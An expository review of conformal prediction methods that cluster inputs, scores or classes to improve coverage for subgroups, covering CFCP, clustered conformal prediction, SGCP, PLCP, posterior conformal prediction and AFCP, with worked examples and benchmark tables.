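Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, also cluster the training embeddings, but they keep a single threshold for everyone. The clusters change the score instead. The method, CFCP, is for classification and works as follows:

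1. Run k-means on the training embeddings, after scaling each one to the same length.
2. Use one part of the calibration set to count how often each label occurs in each cluster. Each case counts fractionally towards several nearby clusters, and the counts are smoothed towards the overall label frequencies.
3. For a new case, average the label frequencies of the nearest clusters, with more weight on the closer ones. Then combine the result with the model's own probabilities: q = r · (cluster frequencies) + (1 − r) · (model probabilities). The weight r, between 0 and 1, is higher when one cluster is clearly the nearest and the nearby clusters have plenty of cases.
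4. Compute scores from q, and use the rest of the calibration set to find one threshold.

Suppose the model gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a horse, and 90% of the images in nearby clusters are horses. With r = 0.5, the combined probability is 75%.

Step 4 is ordinary split conformal prediction with an unusual score, so the basic guarantee is only marginal. The rank argument relies on comparing the new case with calibration cases from the whole population. If q is poor in some cluster, the true answers there can have systematically high scores, and the shared threshold will exclude too many of them. Lavi and colleagues state that they do not claim an exact clusterwise theorem in general.

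They do prove coverage in every region under a much stronger assumption, that q equals the true probability of each label at every input. The proof uses a score that adds the probabilities of all the labels ranked above the true one, plus a random fraction of the true label's own probability. If q is correct, this score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every input, so one threshold gives the intended coverage in every region. But a user cannot confirm that q is correct everywhere, and anyone who had the true probabilities could build good prediction sets without calibration.

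Lavi and colleagues measured coverage by class rather than by cluster. CFCP had the highest share of classes with measured coverage of at least 90% in 15 of 16 comparisons across four test sets and four scores. With the simplest score, CFCP raised this share from 51.6% under ordinary split conformal prediction to 59.2% on CIFAR-100, but only from 49.9% to 50.8% on ImageNet.

This count doesn't measure how poor coverage is in the remaining classes. On a set of scientific abstracts, with the cumulative score described above, CFCP raised the share of adequately covered classes from 54.6% to 63.3% and cut the average set from 3.4 labels to 1.5. But its coverage of the worst class was about 6%, compared with 60% for ordinary split conformal prediction. Lavi and colleagues attribute such failures to the smoothing across clusters and the single threshold, which can dilute rare or unusual classes.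 Classes that aren't rare can also have low coverage. On CIFAR-100, where all classes are equally common, coverage for turtles was only 74%.

A separate threshold for each cluster would restore the exact guarantee, since the proof for fixed clusters works with any score chosen before calibration. But there is too little data to do this well. On CIFAR-100, the best-performing settings mostly used 120 clusters, and the method kept 1,500 cases for the threshold. Each cluster would get 12 or 13 cases on average, barely above the minimum for a finite threshold.

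### One patient, several valid prediction sets

Any clustering fixed before calibration has the same guarantee, so we can't use the guarantee to choose between clusterings, even though the choice determines which patients share a threshold.

A model might predict that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 points. If one clustering places the patient among the hard cases of the earlier example, where the threshold is 4.93, the interval runs from about 5 to 15. If another places the same patient in a cluster with the same mix of easy and hard cases as the population, where the threshold is 2.37, the interval runs from 7.6 to 12.4. The second interval would reassure a doctor who wants a fall of at least 6 points, but the first would not. Both clusterings give 90% coverage, but each averages over a different group of patients, and neither 90% is the probability that the interval is right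 for this particular patient.

The choice of representation probably matters most. K-means depends on distances, so recording age in months instead of years gives age much more influence unless the user standardises the inputs. Embeddings can change the groups completely. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), which corrects predicted probabilities rather than building prediction sets, clustered a stroke dataset using a learned representation. One of its four clusters consisted mainly of patients aged 60 to 78 with high blood sugar, 14.9% of whom had strokes. Another consisted of people aged 13 to 29, almost none of whom had strokes. Clustering the raw measurements produced groups that were less distinct in age and body mass index. Calibrating within either set of clusters would be valid, but the two sets would group different patients together.

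The number of clusters also matters, as the California results show. So does the random seed, because k-means and self-organizing maps can reach different solutions from different starting points. Berthier and colleagues' ten seeds also changed the data split and the trained model, so their results don't isolate the effect of clustering, but they do show how misleading a single run can be. On CIFAR-10, SOCP increased the coverage gap measured on its own map by 0.18 points with one seed, but reduced it by 2.4% on average over all ten.

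Combining several runs reduces this dependence but weakens the guarantee. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses Markov's inequality to combine intervals from several data splits, because results can depend strongly on the split. The same reasoning works for seeds. If each run produces a 95% prediction set, the expected share of runs that miss the true answer is at most 5%, so the chance that half or more of them miss is at most 10%. Keeping every answer that appears in more than half of the sets therefore gives at least 90% marginal coverage. This guarantee does not extend to each cluster, because a run's 95% guarantee applies only within that run's own clusters.

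Even with identical clusters, two hospitals that calibrate on their own patients will get different thresholds. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, prove that for continuous scores this happens with probability one. When they calibrated a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on two independent samples, the resulting sets of possible next words differed in 45% of contexts. They propose that both parties round their thresholds up to a shared grid whose random offset is drawn in advance. Rounding up only enlarges the sets, so coverage stays at or above the target.

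Two hospitals need a lot of data to arrive at the same threshold, however. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bound implies that two hospitals with 10,000 calibration cases each need grid steps of about 4.4 percentage points of coverage for a 90% chance of the same threshold. With 100 cases in a cluster, the step would be far larger than the 10 points between the target and full coverage. For small clusters, it is more practical for the hospitals to share one set of thresholds along with the frozen clusters.

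Some scores also vary because they use a random number drawn for each case, so two patients with identical measurements can get different sets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) argues that such patients should not get different diagnoses, and proposes computing the number from the input itself. Patients with identical measurements then get the same set from any one system, but two hospitals' thresholds can still differ.

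Users can also abuse this freedom to choose. Papamichalis and colleagues consider someone who recalibrates 20 times, each time on a fresh sample, and keeps the result with the lowest coverage, and therefore the smallest sets. By their approximation, this lowers expected coverage by about 1.9 standard deviations. That is nearly 2 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, and nearly 8 in a cluster of 50. Trying 20 clustering seeds on a single calibration set should lower coverage less, because the runs share the same cases, but picking the seed that gives the smallest sets still voids the guarantee. The user has to choose the representation, the number of clusters and the seed before seeing any calibration scores.

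## Clusters drawn from how the model errs

Clustering similar inputs helps only if the model also makes similar errors on them. Grouping cases by their scores is more direct.

### Why matching scores are enough to share a threshold

A group's threshold is a quantile of its scores, so two groups with the same score distribution have the same ideal threshold, however different their members are. Pooling their calibration cases gives a more precise estimate of that threshold.

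Suppose a model's blood pressure predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 3 for patients under 25 and for patients over 80, but only 1 for everyone in between. K-means on age would put the youngest and oldest patients in different clusters. With 50 calibration cases per cluster, the realised coverage in each would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A shared threshold would use all 100 cases and reduce that to about 3 points. A patient of 26 is close in age to a patient of 24 but needs a threshold only a third as high.

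However, the clusters may be hard to interpret. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, points out that very different phenomena can have similar score distributions, so a cluster based on scores may reveal nothing about the process behind the data. With little data, the measured distributions can also differ greatly from the true ones. Dewolf prefers to cluster on side information about the groups when useful information is available. Coverage then drops only slightly as long as the score distribution changes slowly with the features, which it does not do at age 25 in this example.

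The score of a new case depends on its true answer, which is unknown, so nobody can assign the case to a cluster by its score. One solution is to cluster the possible answers instead of the cases. Another is to train a network that predicts the score distribution from the input.

### Clustered conformal prediction, step by step

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, took the first route. They ran pooled calibration with a 90% target on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. Giving each class its own threshold would fix this if every class had enough calibration cases. Clustered conformal prediction gives one threshold to each group of classes with similar scores:

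1. Split the calibration set at random into a clustering part and a threshold part.
2. For each class, take the scores of its cases in the clustering part and list their 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, plus the percentile for the target coverage if it is not already there.
3. At a 90% target, put every class with fewer than nine clustering cases in a "null" group, because it has too few scores for a finite estimate of the highest percentile.
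4. Run k-means on the lists of percentiles, with more weight on classes that have more cases.
5. Calculate one threshold for each cluster from the threshold part. For the null group, use a threshold pooled over the whole threshold part.
6. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate label and keep the label if its score is at or below the threshold for that label's cluster.

If the score is one minus the model's probability for a class, the cluster containing "water jug" might have a threshold of 0.98 and the one containing "flamingo" a threshold of 0.40. The prediction set for a photograph would then include "water jug" if the model gave it a probability of at least 2%, but "flamingo" only if its probability was at least 60%.

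Most of the calibration data goes into finding the clusters. Ding and colleagues set the clustering share to K/(K + 75), where K is the number of classes with enough cases. They chose the number of clusters so that each would have, on average, about 150 or more cases for setting its threshold. On ImageNet, with an average of ten calibration cases per class, these rules used 89% of the data for clustering and formed four clusters. Each class had about nine clustering cases on average, so by a rough calculation nearly half the classes had fewer than nine and went into the null group. With 50 cases per class, the rules formed between seven and twelve clusters. Performance was not particularly sensitive to the clustering share or the number of clusters.

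### The guarantee for a cluster and for a single class

The method's first proposition gives an exact guarantee for each cluster of classes. Among new cases whose true class is in the cluster, the prediction set contains that class with probability at least 1 − α. The clustering does not use the threshold part of the data, so the proof for clusters fixed in advance applies. But the guarantee conditions on the true class, so someone looking at one photograph cannot tell which cluster's guarantee applies.

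The null group has no such guarantee. If its classes are harder than average, even overall coverage can fall below the target. For example, if 5% of cases belong to the null group and have 57% coverage, while the clusters have exactly 90%, overall coverage is 88.4%.

By the second proposition, if all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α. Real classes rarely match exactly, but by a third result, each class still has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε if the KS distance between every pair of classes in the cluster is at most ε. The reasoning is the same as for neighbouring cells on a self-organizing map.

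This bound is often loose because it uses the largest gap between the classes' cumulative curves, while coverage depends only on the gap at the threshold. Suppose a cluster contains two equally common classes whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The KS distance between their absolute errors is 0.19, so the bound guarantees 71% coverage for each class. With plenty of data, the shared threshold is 2.09, and actual coverage is 96% for the easier class and 84% for the harder one. The largest gap occurs at an error of about 1.2, far below the threshold.

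Dewolf found the same weakness in simulated clusters of three normal classes, using a bound based on total variation distance, which is never smaller than the KS distance. A different bound requires no knowledge of the scores. If a class makes up a share λ of its cluster, its coverage is at least 1 − α/λ, because at worst it accounts for all of the cluster's errors. At a 90% target, a class that makes up a third of its cluster has at least 70% coverage. But if 1,000 classes form ten clusters, a typical class makes up about 1% of its cluster, and the bound falls below zero.

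A single ImageNet class therefore has no useful guarantee unless the user knows how far its score distribution is from that of the rest of its cluster. Estimating that distance well takes so many labelled cases from the class that the class could have its own threshold.

### Results on image data, and the problem of rare classes

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with a 90% coverage target, averaging over ten random splits of the data. They measured the coverage gap for each class and averaged the gaps. The table gives the results for two of the datasets, with one minus the model's probability as the score. ImageNet has roughly balanced classes. The iNaturalist wildlife photographs are sorted here into biological families, which vary widely in size.

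| Dataset | Cases per class | Gap, pooled | Gap, one threshold per class | Gap, clustered | Labels per set, pooled / per class / clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 / 354 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 / 23 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 / 5.1 / 2.6 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 / 4.2 / 2.7 |
| iNaturalist | 10 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 / 469 / 3.1 |
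| iNaturalist | 20 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 / 364 / 3.4 |
| iNaturalist | 50 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 / 149 / 3.7 |
| iNaturalist | 75 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 / 55 / 3.8 |

Separate class thresholds produce huge sets mainly because some of the thresholds are infinite. If ImageNet classes have ten calibration cases on average, about a third have fewer than nine by chance, which is too few for a finite threshold, and those 330 or so labels appear in every prediction set. Clustering avoids this, but with so few cases it gains little over pooled calibration, probably because so many classes are in the null group. The benefit is clearest with 20 to 50 cases per class. With 50 cases per class on ImageNet, clustering reduced the gap from 5.3 to 3.1 points and added less than one label to the average set.

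The choice of score mattered about as much. A cumulative score with a penalty for low-ranked labels reduced the gap on ImageNet to 3.0 points with a single pooled threshold, but the average set grew to 5.1 labels. Clustering with the simpler score and 50 cases per class achieved almost the same gap with half as many labels. Without the penalty, the cumulative score gave a pooled gap of about 2.6 points, which clustering reduced only to 2.3. The sets had more than 25 labels either way.

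Based on these results, Ding and colleagues recommended pooled calibration when most classes have fewer than about ten cases, and clustering when most have around 20 to 75. Above that, clustering still works well, and a separate threshold for each class can too if the classes are balanced. They recommended separate thresholds if even the rarest class has about 100 cases. They warned that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

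The 2023 experiments excluded very rare classes because the researchers removed iNaturalist families with fewer than 250 examples to measure coverage properly. Later work on rare classes is less favourable to clustering. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied plant and animal collections with 1,081 and 8,142 species, many of which have only a few images. They note that clustered conformal prediction effectively uses the pooled threshold for classes it can't assign to a cluster. Most threatened species in the plant data are rare, so the species that matter most for conservation may gain nothing from clustering. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) makes the related objection that the method's thresholds are highly unreliable because rare classes have so few examples.

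Ding, Fermanian and Salmon propose two alternatives that don't use clusters. One divides the model's probability for each label by the label's frequency in the training data, which makes rare labels easier to include, and then applies a single threshold. The other takes a weighted average of the pooled threshold and the class's own threshold. This method guarantees only 1 − 2α marginal coverage, or 80% at a 90% target, although measured coverage was close to 90%.

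### A learned mixture of score distributions

Clustering the labels doesn't help a subgroup of patients whose cases are hard whatever their diagnosis. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, instead train a network to predict how the scores are distributed for each input. Their method, SGCP, is for classification and doesn't need to know anyone's race, sex or other protected attributes. It works as follows:

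1. Train the classifier on one half of the training data, and use the other half to learn K cumulative curves, F₁ to F_K. Each curve describes a common pattern of scores, such as mostly low or widely spread. The experiments used three or six.
2. For each input x, have a network assign a weight w_k(x) to each curve, with the weights adding up to 1. The network averages over several random draws to make the weights more stable.
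3. Combine the curves into a predicted score distribution for that input, F̂(s | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) F_k(s).
4. Replace every calibration score s with its predicted percentile, V = F̂(s | x).
5. Find one threshold for these percentiles using the whole calibration set, and keep each candidate label of a new case if its percentile is at or below the threshold.

In the earlier example, the percentile transform puts an error of 2 at the 95th percentile for an easy case, where the standard deviation is 1, but at the 50th for a hard case, where it is 3. A single threshold at the 90th percentile therefore rejects this error for the easy case and accepts it for the hard one. On the original scale, that threshold is 1.64 for easy cases and 4.93 for hard ones, the same values that calibrating each group separately would give. For a case that weights the two curves equally, an error of 2 would be at about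 the 72nd percentile.

SGCP learns the curves and weights by minimising a loss with three terms. The first makes the percentiles within each pattern spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second favours curves that fit the observed scores. The third penalises assigning every case to the same pattern or spreading every case equally over all of them.

SGCP has no clusters with boundaries, so it has no cluster-conditional guarantee. The transform is fixed before calibration, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α even if the curves fit badly. Every subgroup would have the intended coverage if the predicted distribution were exactly right for every input, as with the probabilities in CFCP.

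Otherwise, coverage in a subgroup G is at least 1 − α − Δ_G, where Δ_G is the KS distance between the subgroup's percentiles and those of the whole population. Pooled calibration has a guarantee of the same form, with the original scores in place of the percentiles. SGCP is designed to make Δ_G smaller, but the theorem doesn't bound it. Zhong and colleagues show that Δ_G is at most 2ε if the predicted distribution is within ε of the truth for every input. But without assumptions about the data, a user cannot confirm that condition for any useful ε, for the same reason that pointwise conditional coverage cannot be guaranteed.

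### SGCP on four benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues compared SGCP with seven other methods over 20 runs, with a 90% target. The benchmarks were:

- a synthetic dataset of heart patients, with noisier labels for some combinations of sex and risk type;
- Nursery, a dataset of ranked nursery-school applications, with one group made smaller and noisier;
- MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, with patients grouped by race, gender and public insurance;
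- BACH, a set of 400 breast-tissue images, with the four diagnoses as the groups.

Each cell gives the average coverage gap in percentage points, followed by the average number of labels in a set:

| Method | Synthetic | Nursery | MIMIC-IV | BACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 14.5 / 2.31 | 20.4 / 2.17 | 27.1 / 1.23 | 15.7 / 2.89 |
| Separate thresholds, one attribute at a time | 6.2 / 2.42 | 12.1 / 1.85 | 8.0 / 1.26 | 7.6 / 3.39 |
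| Separate thresholds, all attributes combined | 6.0 / 3.34 | 15.5 / 2.85 | 19.7 / 2.80 | 11.6 / 3.87 |
| RLCP (more weight on nearby cases) | 4.5 / 2.54 | 13.5 / 1.22 | 1.7 / 1.35 | 8.1 / 2.31 |
| Clustered conformal prediction | 4.9 / 2.43 | 12.8 / 1.12 | 3.5 / 1.30 | 10.7 / 3.26 |
| AFCP (picks an attribute for each case) | 4.6 / 2.43 | 14.1 / 1.09 | not run | 6.3 / 2.83 |
| FaReG (groups from a learned representation) | 4.7 / 2.58 | 13.3 / 1.23 | 0.5 / 1.17 | 7.4 / 2.96 |
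| SGCP | 4.2 / 2.23 | 11.8 / 1.09 | 0.8 / 1.11 | 6.2 / 2.22 |

SGCP had the smallest gap on three benchmarks and came second to FaReG on MIMIC-IV, with somewhat smaller sets. Its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

The much larger improvement over pooled calibration is doubtful, because the pooled results are hard to reconcile with the theory. On MIMIC-IV, pooled coverage averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points over the 20 runs. Under the Beta law, the standard deviation should be about 1 point even with only 1,000 calibration cases, and SGCP's coverage on the same benchmark varied by only 0.07. The reported coverage and spread are also the same to two decimal places with 5,000 samples as with the full dataset. On Nursery, pooled coverage averaged 84.2%, and only 48.3% with 500 samples, both below the guaranteed 90%.

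The method with separate thresholds for all attributes combined has a similar problem. If every group has at least 90% coverage on average, the expected gap cannot exceed 18 points, even with a single test case per group, but the reported gap on MIMIC-IV is 19.7 points. Either these baselines contain errors, or the calibration and test cases were not exchangeable. The second explanation seems less likely, because SGCP depends on the same assumption and reached 91.7% coverage on Nursery.

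These benchmarks were also unlikely to reveal the strengths of clustered conformal prediction, since the method is meant for many classes and they have at most six. On BACH, the published rule for choosing the number of clusters would give no more than one.

No method reduced the gap on Nursery below 11 points, partly because of how Zhong and colleagues altered the data. They kept only 10% of the cases from one category of parents, added a random number between −4 and 4 to each of those cases' labels, and rounded the result to one of the four ranks. Even if the original label were known, a prediction set of one label could cover the altered label in this group at most 56% of the time, and a set of three at most 87.5%. Reaching 90% would require sets of all four labels for at least a fifth of these cases. The classifier doesn't see the parents' category, so SGCP can give these cases larger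 sets only if it can identify them from the other inputs.

An ablation that changed one part of SGCP at a time supports grouping by scores. Grouping cases by features instead raised the gap from 0.8 to 4.1 points on MIMIC-IV and from 6.2 to 12.4 on BACH, and it made the prediction sets larger on all four benchmarks. Removing the random draws behind the weights also increased the gap on every benchmark, to 2.4 points on MIMIC-IV.

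Two other medical datasets probably give a better estimate of the improvement over pooled calibration, because the pooled baseline behaved as expected on them, with coverage of about 90.3% and a standard deviation below 1 point. On HAM10000, which has 10,015 skin images, SGCP reduced the gap across combined patient groups from 7.3 to 6.0 points, with almost no change in set size. On the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR, the gap was 1.21 points with SGCP and 1.24 with pooled calibration, a difference well within the variation between runs.

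## Clusters learned from the calibration data itself

Keeping separate data for finding the clusters leaves less for setting the thresholds. In one ImageNet test, clustered conformal prediction used 89% of its calibration cases to find the clusters. If every case could serve both purposes, the thresholds would be based on about nine times as much data. But the rank argument fails when the same scores are used both to choose a group and to set its threshold.

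### How choosing a group distorts its threshold

Suppose a hospital has 20 groups of patients, with 50 calibration cases in each, and the scores have the same distribution in every group. To find a group where the model is reliable, an algorithm calculates each group's threshold at a 90% target and picks the group with the lowest one. Since the groups are equally hard, that threshold is lowest only because the group's calibration cases happened to have unusually small errors. The group therefore has the lowest realised coverage of the 20, typically about 82%. A group picked without looking at the scores would have 90% coverage on average.

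The calibration patients and the new patient are no longer exchangeable, because the algorithm chose the group for its low calibration scores without using the new patient's score.

With 1,000 calibration cases per group, the lowest threshold would typically give 88% coverage, so more data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Searching more groups makes it worse, and a clustering algorithm that can draw boundaries anywhere searches far more than 20. If the algorithm instead picks the group with the highest of the 20 thresholds, coverage is typically about 96% and the intervals are needlessly wide.

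### Partition Learning and its approximate guarantee

One response is to use the data twice and prove that the resulting error is limited. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, do this with Partition Learning Conformal Prediction (PLCP), which learns the groups and their thresholds together from the whole calibration set. Both come from minimising the pinball loss, a penalty for using threshold q on a case with score s:

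- α(q − s) if the score is at or below the threshold;
- (1 − α)(s − q) if the score is above it.

At α = 0.1, a score one unit above the threshold adds nine times as much to the loss as a score one unit below. Raising the threshold by a small amount increases the loss by α times that amount for each score below it and reduces the loss by 1 − α times that amount for each score above it. These changes balance when 90% of the scores are below the threshold, so minimising the loss gives the threshold for 90% coverage.

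The loss also shows which threshold suits a case. For the easy and hard cases in the earlier example, the average losses are:

| Cases | Loss with threshold 1.64 | Loss with threshold 4.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Hard | 1.03 | 0.38 |

PLCP starts without knowing either the groups or the thresholds, so it alternates between them:

1. Choose the number of groups, m. Start with m thresholds and a model, such as a neural network, that gives each input a probability of belonging to each group.
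2. Keep the probabilities fixed and adjust the thresholds to reduce the total pinball loss. Each case counts towards each group in proportion to its probability.
3. Keep the thresholds fixed and adjust the network, so that cases move towards the groups where their loss is lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. For a new input, draw a group at random from its probabilities and use that group's threshold.

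The network has to assign groups from the inputs alone. If it were flexible enough to memorise the calibration cases, it could put each one in the group that best fit its score, and the groups would be useless for new cases.

Kiyani and colleagues bound the mean squared conditional error, which is the squared difference between the coverage at an input and the target, averaged over all inputs. For n independent calibration cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most

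20L · √((ln(2/δ) + m · ln n + C)/n) + 4L · √(V/m) + 2Lλ.

Here C measures the complexity of the family of networks, V is the variance of the ideal threshold across inputs, and λ is the extra loss from using only networks in that family. The proof requires scores between 0 and 1, and L is an upper bound on their density at any input. The first term grows with the number of groups, because all the thresholds have to be learned from the same data. The second term shrinks, because with more groups the learned thresholds can follow the ideal threshold more closely.

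This guarantee applies to the calibration set actually drawn, and it extends to regions the algorithm did not search for. If the error is at most p, coverage in any region containing a share r of the population is within √(p/r) of the target. With p = 0.0025, equivalent to a typical error of 5 percentage points, any region containing a fifth of the population has at least 79% coverage.

In practice, p is never that small. When scores lie between 0 and 1, L is at least 1. With two groups, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the first term alone is about 2.6, while the largest possible error at a 90% target is 0.81. Reducing that term to 0.01, or a typical error of 10 points, would take about 160 million calibration cases, even if C were zero. The bound therefore describes the trade-off between groups and cases but can't certify coverage in a hospital. PLCP also lacks the exact marginal guarantee of split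 conformal prediction.

In experiments, PLCP performs much better than its bound guarantees. In one simulation, ten yes-or-no features affected how noisy the answers were. Kiyani and colleagues identified nine of these features for BatchGCP, a competing method, and none for PLCP. PLCP matched BatchGCP's coverage on the groups defined by those nine features and did better on the tenth. On microscope images of cells, PLCP matched the coverage of Gibbs and colleagues' method with smaller prediction sets. But the simulation used 50,000 calibration cases for 25 groups, or 2,000 per group, so it is weak evidence about how PLCP performs with groups of 50.

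### Posterior conformal prediction and the unknown answer

An exact guarantee is possible if the new case influences the clustering in the same way as every calibration case. The difficulty is that its answer is unknown. Posterior conformal prediction (PCP), the method of Zhang and Candès, tries each candidate answer in turn and relearns the clusters each time. In the May 2026 version, it works as follows for numerical answers:

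1. Add the new case to the calibration set as if the candidate y were its true answer, and compute all n + 1 scores.
2. Choose several score levels in advance, such as nine levels that divide the scores from the training data into tenths. For each case, use its features to estimate the probability of a score below each level. These probabilities give a rough outline of the case's score distribution.
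3. Find J typical score distributions, the clusters, whose weighted averages reproduce these outlines as closely as possible. The weights for each case are its membership probabilities.
4. Draw a cluster m times from the new case's membership probabilities and record how often each cluster comes up.
5. Weight every case, including the new one, by how likely its own membership probabilities were to produce this record.
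6. Keep y if the cases with scores at least as high as the new case's score have more than α of the total weight.

Step 6 replaces the usual threshold with a weighted quantile. If all the weights were equal, it would be ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose the new case belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.9 and to cluster 2 with probability 0.1, and ten draws give cluster 1 nine times. A calibration case with the same membership probabilities has a weight proportional to 0.9⁹ × 0.1, while a case split evenly between the clusters has a weight proportional to 0.5¹⁰. The first case counts about 40 times as much as the second, regardless of the distance between their features.

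The clusters can't be relearned for every possible value of y, but at most ten versions are needed, because the clustering depends on y only through which of the nine levels the new score exceeds. With 10,000 calibration cases, Zhang and Candès computed 1,000 intervals in under ten minutes on a laptop.

PCP guarantees that, for new cases with a given record of draws, the interval contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds at any sample size, provided that the cases are exchangeable and the clustering doesn't depend on their order. It holds even if the mixture model fits badly, but the record is then a poor guide to how hard a case is.

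The record in this guarantee is drawn with the true answer in place of the candidate, so the user can't be certain which record it is. A record also doesn't correspond to a region, because two patients with identical features can get different records by chance, and patients with different membership probabilities can get the same one. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one averages over calibration sets. Zhang and Candès also prove that, for large calibration sets, marginal coverage is close to the target for most of the sets that might be drawn, if the clustering is reasonably stable.

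### Why PCP draws the clusters at random

Conditioning on the membership probabilities themselves, though seemingly simpler, singles out the new case if the probabilities vary continuously, because no two cases then have exactly the same ones. The same problem arose with Santa Clara County.

When the record is random, any of the n + 1 cases could have produced it. By Bayes' rule, each weight in step 5 is exactly the probability that its case is the new one, given the record and the unordered set of all n + 1 cases. The highest scores that together have at most α of the weight therefore include the new score with probability at most α.

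Zhang and Candès use a simulation to show how coverage fails without the random draw. In their example, 60% of cases have scores around 5 and 40% have scores around 10. The high-score cases belong entirely to cluster 1. The low-score cases belong to cluster 1 with probability 0.8 and to cluster 2 with probability 0.2. With a 90% target and unlimited data, this set-up implies the following coverage:

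| Weights | Low-score cases | High-score cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random draw | 90% | 78% | 85% |
| One random draw | 98% | 78% | 90% |
| Ten random draws | 91% | 88% | 90% |

Without a random draw, the threshold for a new high-score case is too low because it puts substantial weight on low-score calibration cases. The threshold for a new low-score case puts no weight on high-score cases, so it is not raised in a way that would offset the extra errors among high-score cases, and even marginal coverage falls below the target.

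One random draw restores the guarantee but doesn't help the high-score cases. If the draw gives cluster 1, the new case has a 45% chance of being a high-score case, and the interval misses 22% of those. It misses almost none of the low-score cases with the same record, so coverage given the record is 90%. That figure holds for the two types together, not for each type, and coverage for the high-score cases is 12 points lower. Ten draws distinguish the two types much better.

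More draws concentrate the weight on fewer cases, and if the new case's own weight exceeds α, the interval is infinite. Zhang and Candès therefore use only the training data to choose the largest number of draws, up to 500, that keeps the effective number of calibration cases above 100 and the new case's average weight at or below 1/30. PCP is less effective when the model's errors vary in many different ways, because it then needs many clusters and has few similar cases for each prediction.

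### Crime rates and medical care

Zhang and Candès tested PCP on a dataset of US communities, using a random forest to predict violent crime rates from 99 features. They repeated the experiment 200 times with a 90% coverage target. To find poorly covered subgroups, they ranked communities by weighted sums of their features and searched for the band with the lowest coverage. Coverage in the worst band was about 80% with ordinary split conformal prediction and about 90% with PCP, and the two methods' intervals were about equally long. Two other methods also reached about 90%, but with longer intervals.

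The clusters were also easy to interpret. One of the three consisted mostly of low-income communities, where the model made larger errors. Population size had little effect on the errors or the membership probabilities. PCP's advantage was smaller in a test on the popularity of news articles, where the method by Gibbs and colleagues produced shorter intervals with only slightly lower coverage in the worst band.

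The second experiment shows that calibrating a named group separately can harm some of its members. Zhang and Candès predicted people's use of medical services from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey. They trained a model to estimate from the other features the probability that a person was female, and treated women with an estimate below 0.5 as a minority within the female group. Giving women their own threshold lowered coverage for this minority, compared with a threshold pooled over both sexes.

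The earlier example of easy and hard cases shows how this can happen. Suppose easy and hard patients are equally common overall, but only a fifth of the women are hard. The pooled threshold is 3.84, which covers 80% of the hard patients. Because most women are easy, the threshold for women alone is lower, at 2.37, and covers only 57% of the hard women. Coverage for women as a group falls from 96% to exactly 90%, and most of that drop comes from the hard women.

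PCP can correct this by giving more weight to women in the calibration data who have a similar estimated probability of being female. The model that estimates this probability is trained on separate data, so PCP doesn't have to relearn anything for each candidate answer. The guarantee then conditions on sex and on a randomised version of the estimate. In the experiment, the intervals became wider for atypical women and narrower for typical ones, and coverage was about 90% for both. The audit grouped women by the same randomised estimate that PCP conditions on, so the result confirms the theorem but doesn't show that coverage holds for other subgroups of women.

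### Correcting for the choice of an attribute

A hospital may have a list of attributes, such as age and sex, without knowing which of them matter. If it calibrates every combination separately, it soon has too few cases for each. In the Nursery dataset of school applications, five attributes form 216 combinations, so even 2,500 calibration cases leave fewer than 12 per combination on average.

Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, instead let an algorithm choose at most one attribute for each new case. Their method, AFCP, corrects for the choice as follows:

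1. Give the new case a placeholder label and add it to the calibration set.
2. Build a prediction set for each case in turn, calibrating on all the others, and note which sets miss the label.
3. For each attribute, find the group with the highest error rate. Choose the attribute with the worst such group if a significance test indicates that its error rate is above α. Otherwise, choose none.
4. Repeat this with every possible label as the placeholder.
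5. Return every label that appears either in the pooled prediction set or in any of the sets calibrated on the new case's group under a chosen attribute.

When the placeholder is the true label, the choice in step 3 treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases. The user doesn't know which placeholder is the true label, but one of them must be, so the final set always includes the labels that the choice made with the true label would give.

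AFCP selects an attribute only if every placeholder leads to the same choice. The theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α among new cases that share a value of that attribute. If AFCP selects no attribute, the guarantee is only marginal. The theorem doesn't ensure that AFCP selects the attribute that matters most, so a group it misses can remain poorly covered.

Looking for the worst-covered group tends to raise that group's threshold, which is safer than lowering it. The other groups under the same attribute are at risk, because when one group has more than its share of the errors, the others have fewer, and their thresholds may be too low. Including the pooled set in step 5 ensures that no group gets a lower threshold than it would have had without the selection.

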